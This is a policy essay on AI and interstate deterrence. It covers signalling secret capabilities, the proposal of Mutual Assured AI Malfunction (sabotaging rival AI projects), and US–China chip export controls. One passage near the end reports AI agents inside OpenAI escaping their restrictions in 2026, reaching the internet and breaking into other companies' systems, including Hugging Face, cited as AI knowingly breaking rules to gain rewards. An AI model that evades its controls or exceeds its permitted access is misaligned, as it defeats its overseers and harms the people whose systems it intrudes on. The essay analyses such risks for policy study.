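If the secret would expire before the rival could counter it, revealing it costs nothing.

| Situation | L | m | Revealing is better if a month of deterrence is worth at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow technology | 60 months | 12 months | 4 times a month of secret advantage |
| Secrets expire sooner | 18 months | 12 months | Half as much |
| Countermeasures also arrive sooner | 18 months | 2 months | 8 times as much |
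| Everything six times faster than in the first row | 10 months | 2 months | 4 times as much |

Whether a state should reveal a secret capability to deter a rival depends on the ratio between how long the capability would stay useful if kept secret and how long the rival would need to counter it once revealed. A state loses little by revealing a capability that will soon be obsolete, but it loses more if the rival can counter it quickly. AI may shorten both times. If it shortens both by a factor of six, the best choice stays the same, but a demonstration that would have deterred the rival for twelve months deters it for only two, so the state needs something new to show six times a year.

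The formula leaves out reputation. A rival that has watched a state produce a better model every few months may assume that the state has a better one now, even though its last demonstration is out of date. The formula also treats every month alike. A state that expects a crisis soon might save its demonstration for then, but the secret could lose its value first, or the rival might not have time to check what it has seen.

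### Huawei's phone

On 29 August 2023, Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro smartphone while Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary responsible for chip export controls, was visiting China. As Quartz reported, Huawei did not disclose the design of the processor, so outsiders had to take the phone apart. TechInsights, a teardown firm, found a chip that SMIC, the leading Chinese chipmaker, had made with a 7-nanometre process. It was the most advanced Chinese manufacturing that TechInsights had documented.

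China could not have bluffed about this, because a working chip is physical evidence. But Global Voices (2023) noted that SMIC had not revealed its yield, which earlier reports had put at around 50% for its previous process. A yield that low would make the chips expensive. The phone also contained memory from South Korea's SK Hynix. A foreign official could therefore infer that SMIC could make such chips without the best lithography machines, but not how many, at what price, or whether it could make good AI processors.

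Washington already knew something about the capability. According to DW, TechInsights had reported a year earlier that SMIC might have made 7-nanometre chips. The phone then showed the capability in a product that people could buy.

The intended audience is less clear. Chinese customers were an obvious one, and Chinese chip shares rose. The analyst Bill Bishop called the timing an "orchestrated snub" to Raimondo, and ChinaTalk's *Huawei's Breakthrough* (2023) agreed. Lim (2023), in *Why U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo is calling Huawei’s new phone*, described it as a coincidence. The timing alone does not show who the intended audience was.

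If Beijing did mean to discourage further controls by showing that they would fail, the attempt went badly. Raimondo called the reports "incredibly disturbing" and asked for different tools to enforce the rules. The Biden administration opened an investigation, and some Republicans wanted tighter restrictions. A display of resilience deters further pressure only if the rival concludes that controls are futile, and the evidence also supported the conclusion that they had been too weak.

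### Models, parades and exercises

AI model releases also reach foreign governments, although companies aim them mainly at customers and investors. DeepSeek's R1 shook American confidence whether or not anyone in Beijing intended it as a signal. A model with published weights is hard to fake because outsiders can test it. A benchmark score is easier to inflate, for instance by training the model on similar questions. Customers will notice if a released model falls short of its score, but a score for an unreleased model lacks that check.

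In each case the rival learns only a lower bound on what the developer can do, and little about military strength. A high score in programming suggests that a country could produce good cyber weapons, but not that its armed forces have done so or would use them.

Military displays show a rival the equipment but not the software. On 3 September 2025 China paraded land-, sea- and air-launched nuclear missiles through Beijing, along with uncrewed aircraft and underwater drones. The guests included Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong Un, but the audience at home was just as important. American analysts could see the missiles and vehicles, though some might have been mock-ups. They could not tell whether a drone would find its own targets or needed constant guidance. Lonergan argues that opacity and secrecy make AI especially hard to brandish in this way.

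Appearances can also mislead a rival. Holmes recalls the strategist Edward Luttwak's observation that Soviet warships in the Cold War looked formidable with their missiles and guns on deck, while superior American ships kept many of their missiles inside the hull. A country whose main advantage is in software has the same difficulty, because rivals can't easily see its strength.

Exercises are harder to fake than parades because many units have to work together. In late December 2025, soon after Washington announced a large arms sale to Taiwan, China held live-fire exercises around the island and practised blockading its ports. Taiwan and the United States could judge how quickly Chinese forces assembled and how well they coordinated. The exercises revealed less about whether China would attack, because a government that only wanted to intimidate Taiwan would hold the same ones.

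A state demonstrates a capability most convincingly by using it. In June 2025, American stealth bombers struck Iran's underground nuclear sites, which showed Chinese observers that the United States could plan such a raid in secret and carry it out over a great distance. But Israel had already damaged Iran's air defences, and Iran had no nuclear weapons, so the raid was much weaker evidence that the United States could or would do the same to China.

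### Signals of restraint

A state may also need to show that it will not use its strength. Yoder argues that this is generally harder than showing resolve. One reason is that a rival cannot easily tell which issue a friendly act is about. If China shared research on preventing AI accidents, for instance, it might be doing so only because it fears accidents, and the gesture would reveal little about its plans for Taiwan.

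*Decoding Intentions* (2023) was an early attempt to apply signalling theory to AI. The paper, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives examples of each of Quek's mechanisms. A government could tie its hands with public commitments to test AI models, sink costs into testing facilities, accept the continuing expense of accounting for chips in data centres, or invest in AI whose workings people can understand. The last is a reducible cost, because the investment may pay for itself later.

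Building testing facilities and making its AI easier to understand would be weak evidence that a state has peaceful intentions, because an aggressive state also wants weapons that work reliably. Accounting for chips is better evidence if foreigners can check the records, because a secret project would then be harder to hide.

Patell and Guest show why sunk costs fail to reassure rivals who fear that a country will use powerful AI to dominate them. Suppose that avoiding a preventive attack is worth 50 to the United States, and that an aggressive United States also expects to gain 100 by dominating its rivals later. A restrained government would accept a sunk cost of up to 50 to reassure its rivals, but an aggressive one would accept up to 150. The aggressive state can therefore copy any signal that the restrained state would be willing to send. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

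A penalty for breaking a promise works better in principle, because only the aggressive state expects to incur it. In this example the penalty would have to exceed 100. Patell and Guest doubt that damage to the country's reputation would be enough. American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, and by then foreign governments might be too weak to do so.

Patell and Guest therefore consider a more concrete penalty, in which the United States would house many of its AI chips in a country over which it had little control. American companies could use the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. However, a state strong enough to dominate its rivals might be able to take the chips back. The chips would also quickly become obsolete, so the penalty would weaken unless the United States kept replacing them.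 Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such an arrangement today.

More ordinary measures include requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike, appointing officials with a record of restraint, and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that AI models follow. Each is weak alone, and some could backfire. A new rule about AI-designed weapons might reassure China about how they would be used but also convince it that they would be built. Patell and Guest argue that modest signals may still be worthwhile, because rivals do not know whether AI will make domination possible or whether the United States would want it. A small increase in their confidence in US restraint might be enough to keep them from attacking.

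### Mixed messages

Private developers complicate all these signals because they may contradict their own government. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude model without guardrails. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned about domestic mass surveillance and weapons that choose whom to kill. A Chinese official who took Anthropic's rules as a sign of American restraint would have had to reconsider on learning that the armed forces wanted them removed. If the official instead took the Pentagon's position as settled policy, they might have underestimated how far a supplier could constrain it.

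The same act can also affect a company and its government differently. A company that publishes a powerful model may win customers while its government loses a military secret. If a company delays a release because it lacks chips, a foreign intelligence service might suspect a secret state project. CSET recommends that governments and companies coordinate their messages, but a rival that already sees private firms as arms of the state may take this coordination as confirmation.

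Policy reversals weaken tied hands and installment costs, because both depend on what the state will do later. Washington has repeatedly both loosened and tightened its limits on chip sales to China, so Chinese leaders have reason to doubt that any given rule will last. In the earlier example, the penalty for backing down had to exceed 120 to deter a bluffer. A penalty of 160 would be enough, but if the government had an even chance of escaping it by announcing a change of policy, the expected penalty would be only 80.

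Governments sometimes have good reasons to change course, such as new evidence about a rival's technology. If they say in advance what would make them change, observers can tell a planned adjustment from a loss of resolve. For example, Washington could announce that it will relax a limit on a type of chip once China makes an equivalent in large numbers. Relaxing the limit then would follow the stated policy, so it need not make Washington's other threats less believable.

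## Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project

A government that doubts a rival's promises of restraint could threaten to sabotage the rival's AI project before it produces an overwhelming advantage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make this threat central to *Superintelligence Strategy*, published that March. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Each great power would expect its rivals to sabotage any attempt to dominate them through AI, so none would try.

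MAIM is aimed at bids for dominance and would not stop a country from building AI or being ahead in it. The main example of such a bid is an "intelligence recursion", in which many AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. Rivals would have reason to fear that the developer could use the result to dominate them, or could lose control of it, in which case the AI could threaten everyone, including the developer's allies.

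The proposed responses form a ladder that starts with covert interference, moves to open cyberattacks and physical attacks on AI facilities if that fails, and ends, as a last resort, with attacks on targets unrelated to AI. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that a ladder gives the target chances to back down and lets the attacker learn what works. The lower rungs are deterrence by denial because they make the project fail, while the top rung, which hits unrelated targets, is deterrence by punishment.

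Several measures are meant to keep this deterrence stable. Governments would tell each other which projects they could not tolerate and how they would respond. They would build data centres far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people, and learn to tell dangerous projects from ordinary commercial services. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add that states should avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation. Governments would eventually agree to inspections to supplement spying.

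Hendrycks and colleagues offer MAIM both as a policy and as a description of what states will do by default. They think great powers already have the motive and the means to sabotage each other's projects, so governments can only choose how orderly the sabotage will be. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore answer many warnings about accidental war by arguing that the danger comes from racing to superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. That reply depends on the description being right. If states would otherwise leave each other's projects alone, a policy of preparing attacks would create much of the danger it was meant to manage.

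### How MAIM differs from mutual assured destruction

The name recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after absorbing a nuclear attack, but the two arrangements work quite differently.

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What a state threatens | The rival's cities | The rival's AI project |
| When it must act | After the rival attacks | Before the rival's project succeeds |
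| What triggers the response | A nuclear attack | A judgement that a project has become too dangerous |
| What has to stay intact | Enough weapons to retaliate | Each side's ability to reach the other's project |

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a simple formula to show why secure nuclear forces make waiting safe. Let π be the chance that a first strike disarms the rival, D the damage from retaliation if it does not, and I the cost of launching the strike. The strike is worthwhile only if the prize for disarming the rival exceeds

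(I + (1 − π)D)/π.

If D is 100 and I is 1, the prize must exceed about 12 to justify a strike with a 90% chance of working, and 910 to justify one with a 10% chance. A state whose weapons are hard to destroy can therefore wait calmly. The paper assumes that a state which loses the race to advanced AI has no such protection, because the winner dominates it in every field. On that assumption, a threat to sabotage a rival's project is useless unless the state carries it out before the rival wins.

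The evidence on submarines and mobile missiles does not fully support the assumption that China would be unable to retaliate with nuclear weapons once the United States had built superintelligence. If China could still retaliate, it would have much less need to attack American data centres beforehand.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), list features of MAD that MAIM lacks or may lack, including an unmistakable trigger, a visible attack, a known attacker and near-certain retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAD is the wrong standard because MAIM relies on stopping a dangerous project pre-emptively, not on retaliation. They compare this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They also hope for less from MAIM than MAD achieved, since it only has to hold for some years, until states can reach a verifiable agreement.

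The reply is fair, but it leaves the long nuclear peace offering little support for MAIM. Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, goes further in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, arguing that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. MAD kept the peace because neither side could gain from striking first, whereas MAIM requires both sides to be permanently ready to strike first.

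### Would rivals find the bid intolerable?

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state with sole access to superintelligence could invent and deploy weapons faster than anyone could respond. An American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia, for example.

Mazarr doubts that any government will face such a stark moment. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and to be much better at some things than others, with years between many discoveries and their practical use. He also notes that, according to most reports, Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which applying AI widely matters as much as having the best model. Wildeford and Delaney add that China might steal the leading model.

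Defenders of MAIM reply that a small gap today is weak evidence about the future, because automated research could widen it. Hendrycks and Khoja do not think a government can stake its security on the hope that AI companies are wrong about this. Another defender, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, argues that stealing the leader's model would itself be a kind of MAIM attack, because it would narrow the gap.

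Chinese officials appear to be taking the threat from American AI more seriously. Gunitsky (2026), in *We're all going to die?*, reports that in September China's state security minister wrote that American AI poses serious risks to Chinese infrastructure. But a government that fears damage to its infrastructure may respond by improving its defences, and would risk war only if it feared subjugation.

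Nuclear weapons might deter even a government that did fear subjugation. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* allows that a government might risk nuclear war, as the United States did during the Cuban Missile Crisis, if it became evident that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

The country most willing to sabotage a rival's AI project might be one that is not competing for the lead. China can hope to catch up with the United States in AI, but Russia has little chance of doing so. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country in Russia's position might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. An understanding between the United States and China would not remove that danger.

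### Would they notice in time?

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that MAIM relies too much on watching chips and data centres, which might show no trace of an important new algorithm. American analysts could just as easily see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a rush to build superintelligence.

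More spying would reduce these errors, but a spy who monitors a rival's progress can also steal its methods. Arnold expects governments to respond with more secrecy, and perhaps with false information that makes their projects look less advanced. Each side would then have more reason to distrust reassuring evidence.

Even accurate intelligence could come too late. Abecassis thinks an intelligence recursion might run its course before a rival could identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections allow months to years. Suppose a government needs four months to notice a recursion, two to confirm it and decide what to do, and one to act. It could stop a year-long recursion with five months to spare, but would be four months too late to stop one that lasted three months.

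A slow recursion could also undermine MAIM, because rivals might keep up and have no reason to attack. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney therefore argues that MAIM works best when progress is fast enough to frighten rivals but slow enough for them to detect. He thinks a process lasting months to years would probably qualify. As automated research improves, it narrows this window. Outsiders also have difficulty detecting it, since the same chips can serve customers one week and run research agents the next.

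Hendrycks and Khoja answer that more transparency would let states set earlier limits with a wider margin of safety. Hendrycks and colleagues had argued that the threat of sabotage would give governments the leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state needs the threat to obtain inspections but cannot credibly threaten to punish violations it is unable to detect without them. The state could instead threaten something else the rival values, but that would amount to blackmail over assets with no clear link to dangerous AI.

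### Would sabotage work, and for how long?

Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier development depends on a few enormous data centres, which are hard to hide underground because they give off so much heat. They add that most AI companies have poor security, and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best hardware for months or years.

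These claims are compatible because they concern different goals. An attacker might need to reach only a few sites to interrupt one large training run. To stop a country from doing advanced AI research at all, it would have to reach the rest of that country's data centres too.

Abecassis expects sabotage to delay a project without stopping it. Developers watch training closely and can return to an earlier version if something goes wrong. Stuxnet probably affected only about 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis has taken part in, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects covertly. This slowed both countries, but no combination of spying, cyberattacks and physical strikes halted development. A few games cannot show what would happen in reality, but the result is plausible.

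Suppose an AI project needs 24 months of uninterrupted work, and a rival's attacks destroy two months' worth of progress every six months. The project would take 34 months. The attacks would stop it permanently only if each one destroyed as much progress as the developers had made since the last. If both countries suffered the same losses, both would slow down and neither would gain on the other.

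Delay may not be much of a deterrent when the prize is large. A project that costs 10 and would be worth 100 if it succeeded is worth attempting unless sabotage has more than a 90% chance of stopping it. If success would be worth 1,000, that chance would have to exceed 99%. Abecassis accepts that cautious leaders might hold back even if sabotage were less likely to work than this, because they would be risking a huge investment and perhaps a war. But leaders who feared for their country's survival might take the risk.

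Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state has little reason to give in to the threat, because it would lose its AI programme, which is roughly what it would lose in the attack. It might as well carry on and hope to avoid an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage could be useful even against a state that refused to stop. If its rivals reserved their most severe threats for an intelligence recursion, that state would have reason to choose a safer method. It would also have to spend money and time on protection, and its refusal to negotiate would be evidence of hostile aims. This answers the RAND objection well if the safer methods are allowed to continue, but less well if the threat covers most of what a leading AI company does.

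Protection could change the balance in either direction. A developer could spread its work over many sites or move it into hardened underground ones. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) point out that in a world kept in check by sabotage, AI companies would have to be secure enough to keep their models from terrorists, yet open enough for foreign governments to observe and disrupt them. They think current projects are probably visible and vulnerable enough, because training a frontier model takes many thousands of chips. They warn that this could change, and they rate the risk of war as high in a world that relies on sabotage.

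### Where is the line?

Unlike a nuclear attack, the automation of AI research is gradual and can be mistaken for normal business. Coding agents already do much of the engineering at AI companies, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that this may be the early stage of AI improving itself. A developer could use what strategists call "salami slicing", handing over a little more of its research to AI every month without ever taking a step that seemed to justify an attack.

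Drawing the line when a model gains a dangerous ability, rather than when someone uses it to automate research, creates other problems. Abecassis notes that developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and a model's abilities can grow considerably after its main training. A company trying only to improve a model's programming might also make it better at AI research.

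Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the power grid. Delaney gives a similar example of Russian aircraft near NATO territory. Russia does not know exactly what would get one shot down, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that NATO would never shoot one down. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a threshold as vague as "AGI" would not work, and they propose regular talks to clarify the limits.

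Vague threats work best when a state loses little by staying well away from the line that would trigger them. Russia gives up little by leaving the American power grid alone. But an AI company that stayed equally far from automated research would have to sacrifice much of its ordinary progress, and its government might fall behind a rival that took more risks. A cautious state has to forgo more useful work when the line is vaguer.

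Abecassis would move the line that triggers sabotage to something easier to see, such as advanced chip production or the concentration of chips in data centres. A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, suggests threatening to sabotage any project that tries to build a large underground data centre. Each possible line has a drawback.

| Possible line | What a rival could see | Drawback |
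|---|---|---|
| Building very large data centres | Construction and power supplies, months or years ahead | Covers ordinary commercial growth |
| Moving AI work underground | Excavation and cooling equipment | A peaceful state might also want protection |
| Training a model able to automate research | Little without spies or inspectors | Developers may not know what the model can do |
| Running fully automated research | Little, because the buildings and chips may look the same | Leaves the least time to respond |

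An early line is easier to enforce, but it forbids more legitimate activity. It also makes an attack harder to justify, because a government would have to explain why it had bombed a building site when its own companies had similar ones.

### Would retaliation stay limited?

Wildeford and Delaney's main objection to MAIM is that a rival could deter the sabotage. In its 2018 review of nuclear policy, the first Trump administration said that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might prefer to risk American dominance than to risk nuclear war. A missile attack on an American data centre would be even more dangerous than a cyberattack.

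Hendrycks and Khoja's power grid example can count against their argument, because if a vague American threat is enough to protect the grid, it might also protect American data centres.

In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja say they expect governments to begin to regard building superintelligence as an act of aggression once security officials grasp what is at stake. A state that sabotaged a bid for total dominance could then defend its action as proportionate. They note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Attitudes may well change, but a state that struck before they did would look like the aggressor to most of the world. The target would also have to accept that its own project was an act of aggression, and it would be much harder to persuade than onlookers.

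The victim's response would depend partly on whether the attacker was restraining its own AI projects. Delaney argues that the United States would probably escalate if China attacked American projects while racing ahead with its own, but might accept a slowdown that applied to both. American voters care more about avoiding a world war than about dominating China. Yet leaders might find it humiliating to negotiate under attack, and critics could accuse them of giving in to blackmail. If the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan, strikes on data centres would seem less extraordinary and restraint would be harder.

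Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China would expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he puts the chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage at 60%, and the chance that the United States would then back down at 60%. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that MAIM describes what will happen. The figures are personal judgements, but even 80% at each step would give only about an even chance. His estimates also give a 17% chance that China carries out damaging attacks and the United States does not back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4), which is the outcome most likely to lead to a wider war.

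Deterrence can also support the opposite policy, which is to prevent sabotage. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) compares MAIM with a 2022 proposal by Baum and colleagues, in which states threaten to retaliate for attacks on essential AI infrastructure. Rival AI powers could then coexist because neither dared to sabotage the other. If both threats were believable, a state might fear retaliation if it sabotaged a rival and also fear being sabotaged if it raced ahead. The outcome would depend on which it feared more.

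### Cheap sabotage and mistaken attacks

Debs and Monteiro's model of preventive war helps explain why sabotage is a more believable threat than war but more dangerous to rely on. Covert sabotage costs far less than an invasion, so a rival has more reason to believe the threat, but a state also needs less evidence to carry it out.

In the earlier worked example, where a war meant a loss of 0.2, attacking without proof made sense only if there was at least a 50% chance that the target was arming. If sabotage achieved the same result with a loss of 0.02, a 5% chance would be enough. The flagged ship in the earlier example had an 8% chance of carrying weapon components, which would be high enough to justify sabotage but far too low to justify a war.

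Targets would respond to the greater danger by arming less. With the other numbers unchanged, including a 50% chance of detecting a state that is arming, the target would arm about 10% of the time instead of 67%. The deterrer would still attack in about half of all confrontations, and 86% of the states it attacked would not have been arming. This is a success if the goal is to prevent secret projects, but a country that was attacked despite keeping its promises would have a reason to stop keeping them.

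Sabotage is less tempting if it might fail or escalate. If it worked only half the time, the suspicion needed to justify it would double to 10%. A one-in-ten chance of escalation to the full war would add 0.02 to its expected cost and double the threshold again, to 20%. Fear of escalation protects innocent states from attacks on mere suspicion, but it also makes the threat less believable to guilty ones. A government therefore cannot easily make MAIM more credible without making mistaken attacks more likely.

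One mistake could also lead to another. Arnold describes a spiral in which each side expects to be attacked as soon as it seems close to superintelligence, and so wants to attack first. Rehman and colleagues warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side studies the other's progress with near-paranoid intensity.

### When nobody ordered the attack

Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not require the victim to know who sabotaged its project. This holds for denial, since a project that keeps failing is a bad investment whoever is responsible, but not for the escalation ladder. They want a rival to learn from early sabotage that it has crossed a line, but it cannot learn this from a malfunction it attributes to bad luck or to someone else. The attacker could claim responsibility, but that would invite retaliation.

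Wildeford and Delaney warned in 2025 that AI systems might themselves become the attackers, with no clear operator to blame. Something like this happened a year later. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), a post marking a year since the book of the same name, describes how AI agents inside OpenAI began to escape their restrictions in May 2026 and soon reached the internet. In July they broke into other companies' systems. OpenAI gave no public account until the end of July, and outsiders learned in August that the episode was much worse than OpenAI had first suggested.

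One target was Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites the attack as evidence that AI systems will knowingly break rules to get the rewards they are trained to seek. No government wanted the attack, and OpenAI had not ordered it.

If the agents had broken into a Chinese AI laboratory instead, officials in Beijing would have had to decide whether the break-in was an accident, a company's espionage or the first step in an American escalation. Washington could truthfully have denied involvement, but it would have issued the same denial if it had been responsible. The best evidence would have been in OpenAI's records, which China would have had to request and then trust. China's internet regulator has warned about advanced models escaping from the closed environments where developers test them, according to Gunitsky, so Chinese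 officials at least know that such accidents happen.

That knowledge would help only up to a point. If there were ten intrusions that nobody ordered for every deliberate one, a victim that had no other evidence and treated each as an attack by a foreign state would be wrong ten times out of eleven. If it dismissed them all as accidents, foreign states could hide their sabotage among them. A prompt warning from the company or government responsible would be valuable, because a state that had ordered an attack would be unlikely to announce it while it was under way.

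### Vulnerable projects or resilient ones

More recent proposals from RAND aim to make sabotage pointless. Mazarr suggests that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Each would also watch the other closely, keep up in AI, and disperse and protect its facilities so that no attack could cripple them. In their 2026 strategy for getting through the arrival of AGI, Frelinger and Mueller similarly favour making the AI industry more resilient over restricting progress.

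Mazarr and the supporters of MAIM give opposite advice about protecting data centres because they disagree about what a lead in AI would bring. If rivals could tolerate the lead, protection would calm both sides, since neither would gain much by attacking or need to. But if the lead would be decisive, rivals of a well-protected project would have to submit or launch a much larger attack. Mazarr acknowledges that leaders who expected a sudden, overwhelming advantage might act dangerously even if they were mistaken, although he thinks slow, uneven progress will reassure them.

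Protecting AI projects could be risky while the work is under way. Moving or reinforcing large data centres would take years, and rivals could see the work by satellite. A rival that believed a project was dangerous would know it was running out of time to stop it, which is when preventive attacks are most tempting. A promise not to attack would be least reliable during those years, though the risk would be smaller if both countries protected their facilities at the same pace.

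According to Delaney, a government that wanted MAIM to work would build its data centres in remote places, make rivals more aware of the dangers of superintelligence, and keep its security below the level needed to stop the most capable foreign spies. A government that wanted to win the race would instead harden and disperse its facilities and promise severe retaliation for any attack. The choice depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely developers are to keep control of superintelligence without a slowdown, and how much worse a future dominated by one country would be than a shared one. Delaney recommends research on verification to both camps, because it would give either the option of negotiating a limit.

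## Chip export controls as denial and as threat

A government that wants to slow a rival's AI project without attacking it can block chip exports to that rival. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China since October 2022. Washington can tighten or loosen these controls in small steps, and they are much less likely than sabotage to start a war.

### Three uses of the same control

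A state can use export controls for denial, deterrence or compellence. Denial weakens a rival regardless of what the rival intends to do. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the real target of the American controls is advanced AI. Chips matter because training a leading model took about 25,000 of them in 2023 and could take millions by 2030. To deter a rival, a state keeps a control in reserve and warns the rival what would trigger it, such as a blockade of Taiwan. To compel a rival, a state uses a control to extract a concession, such as a resumption of mineral exports, and lifts the control when the rival complies.

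Pursuing one of these aims can defeat another. Suppose that a sanction would cost the target S, and that the target would gain G from the forbidden act. Let a be the chance that it suffers the sanction if it acts, and h the chance that it suffers the sanction even if it holds back. The threat works only if

S(a − h) > G.

Suppose a sanction would inflict a loss of 30 on the target (S), and the target would gain 12 by acting (G). If the chance of being sanctioned is 80% when it acts (a) and 10% when it holds back (h), holding back reduces its expected loss by 21. That is more than the 12 it would gain by acting, so the threat works. If h rises to 50%, holding back reduces the expected loss by only 9, and the threat fails. When a sanction is already in force with no prospect of relief, a and h are both 100%, so the sanction deters nothing. Washington could still threaten harsher controls, but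 each tightening leaves less to threaten. It could also offer relief, but that would work only if China believed the offer.

The scope of the controls also affects h. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* describes how a policy meant for a few sensitive technologies has spread to whole supply chains, including biotechnology and green technology. The more Washington restricts regardless of what China does, the less China gains by holding back.

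Every use of a control also encourages the target to find substitutes. Even a threat that Washington never carries out has this effect, because prudent buyers prepare for a cut-off. If Chinese firms responded by replacing a fifth of their remaining American chips with Chinese ones each year, the threat would lose almost half its force in three years.

### Chokepoints

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain why only some states can make such threats. Global networks for money, data and goods tend to concentrate around a few hubs. A state whose laws bind a hub can cut rivals off from the network (the "chokepoint effect") and monitor what passes through the hub (the "panopticon effect"). The United States has used both powers through SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries messages between banks. American officials used SWIFT's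 records to trace terrorist money after 2001, and in 2012 the company disconnected Iranian banks under European and American pressure.

Under the foreign direct product rule, the US government claims authority over goods that foreign companies make with American technology or equipment. ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* cites the analyst Gregory Allen's view that the rule's December 2024 version could cover chipmaking tools "made by any company on Earth". In practice, the US needs its allies to cooperate, which costs them money. For example, China accounted for 29% of the Dutch toolmaker ASML's sales in 2023.

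Both effects weaken as the rival leaves the network. If Chinese companies replaced American chips with their own, Washington would lose its ability to cut them off and much of its view of what they were doing.

### Controls and reversals

The Biden administration introduced its chip export controls in October 2022 and widened them in October 2023 and December 2024. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* describes their aim as making the American lead in compute as large as possible, which is a form of denial. Chinese officials could infer from the controls that Washington would bear commercial losses to hold China back, but not what China could do to get the controls eased.

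The lesson became less clear in 2025. In January the outgoing administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide under a tiered system. In May, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It had also banned sales to China of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* explains that supporters of the ban considered the H20 the last hardware chokepoint because it ran trained models well. Trump lifted the ban within months. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) attributes the change to personal lobbying by Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Beijing could infer that a company with access to the president might persuade him to lift a control that national security officials considered vital.

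Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he wanted to sell China enough chips for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". The strategy was sound in principle, because a supplier can only threaten to cut off a customer who depends on it. But announcing it gave China a reason not to buy. Chinese officials soon told developers to avoid the H20, and a few weeks later China's internet regulator banned purchases of all Nvidia chips.

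The Institute for Progress (IFP) suggested another possible motive, that Beijing was holding out for the B30A, a more powerful Nvidia chip. A refusal to buy can be a bargaining tactic as well as a step towards self-reliance, and outsiders cannot easily tell which it is. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) criticises a broader assumption in Washington that other governments will readily trade sovereignty for access to American technology.

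### Rare earths and the truce

China also controls chokepoints in raw materials. It produces 99% of the world's low-purity gallium, a metal used in chips and military electronics, and about 80% of its natural graphite, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). In December 2024 China responded to new US chip controls by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In October 2025 it announced much broader controls on rare earths, metals used to make the strong magnets in motors and missiles.

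China's rare-earth controls worked as compellence, a threat that got the United States to suspend a technology restriction. At a summit in South Korea on 30 October, the two governments agreed to what TBPN Digest's *Former NSC official Chris McGuire on the US-China tech freeze* (2025) calls a freeze-for-freeze. Washington suspended a rule that extended its export blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies, and Beijing paused its rare-earth controls.

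In December 2025 Trump decided to allow sales of the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) records that on 13 January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse such exports and began reviewing them case by case. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that Trump seemed to have received nothing in return, and saw little logic in withholding the chips during the October talks and then allowing their sale six weeks later. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) attributed the decision to fear of disrupted trade. Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction* saw the decision as an auction in which the US government took a share of the proceeds. Chinese officials could not be sure whether they had frightened Washington or it simply wanted the money, and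 the two explanations imply very different US responses to the next threat.

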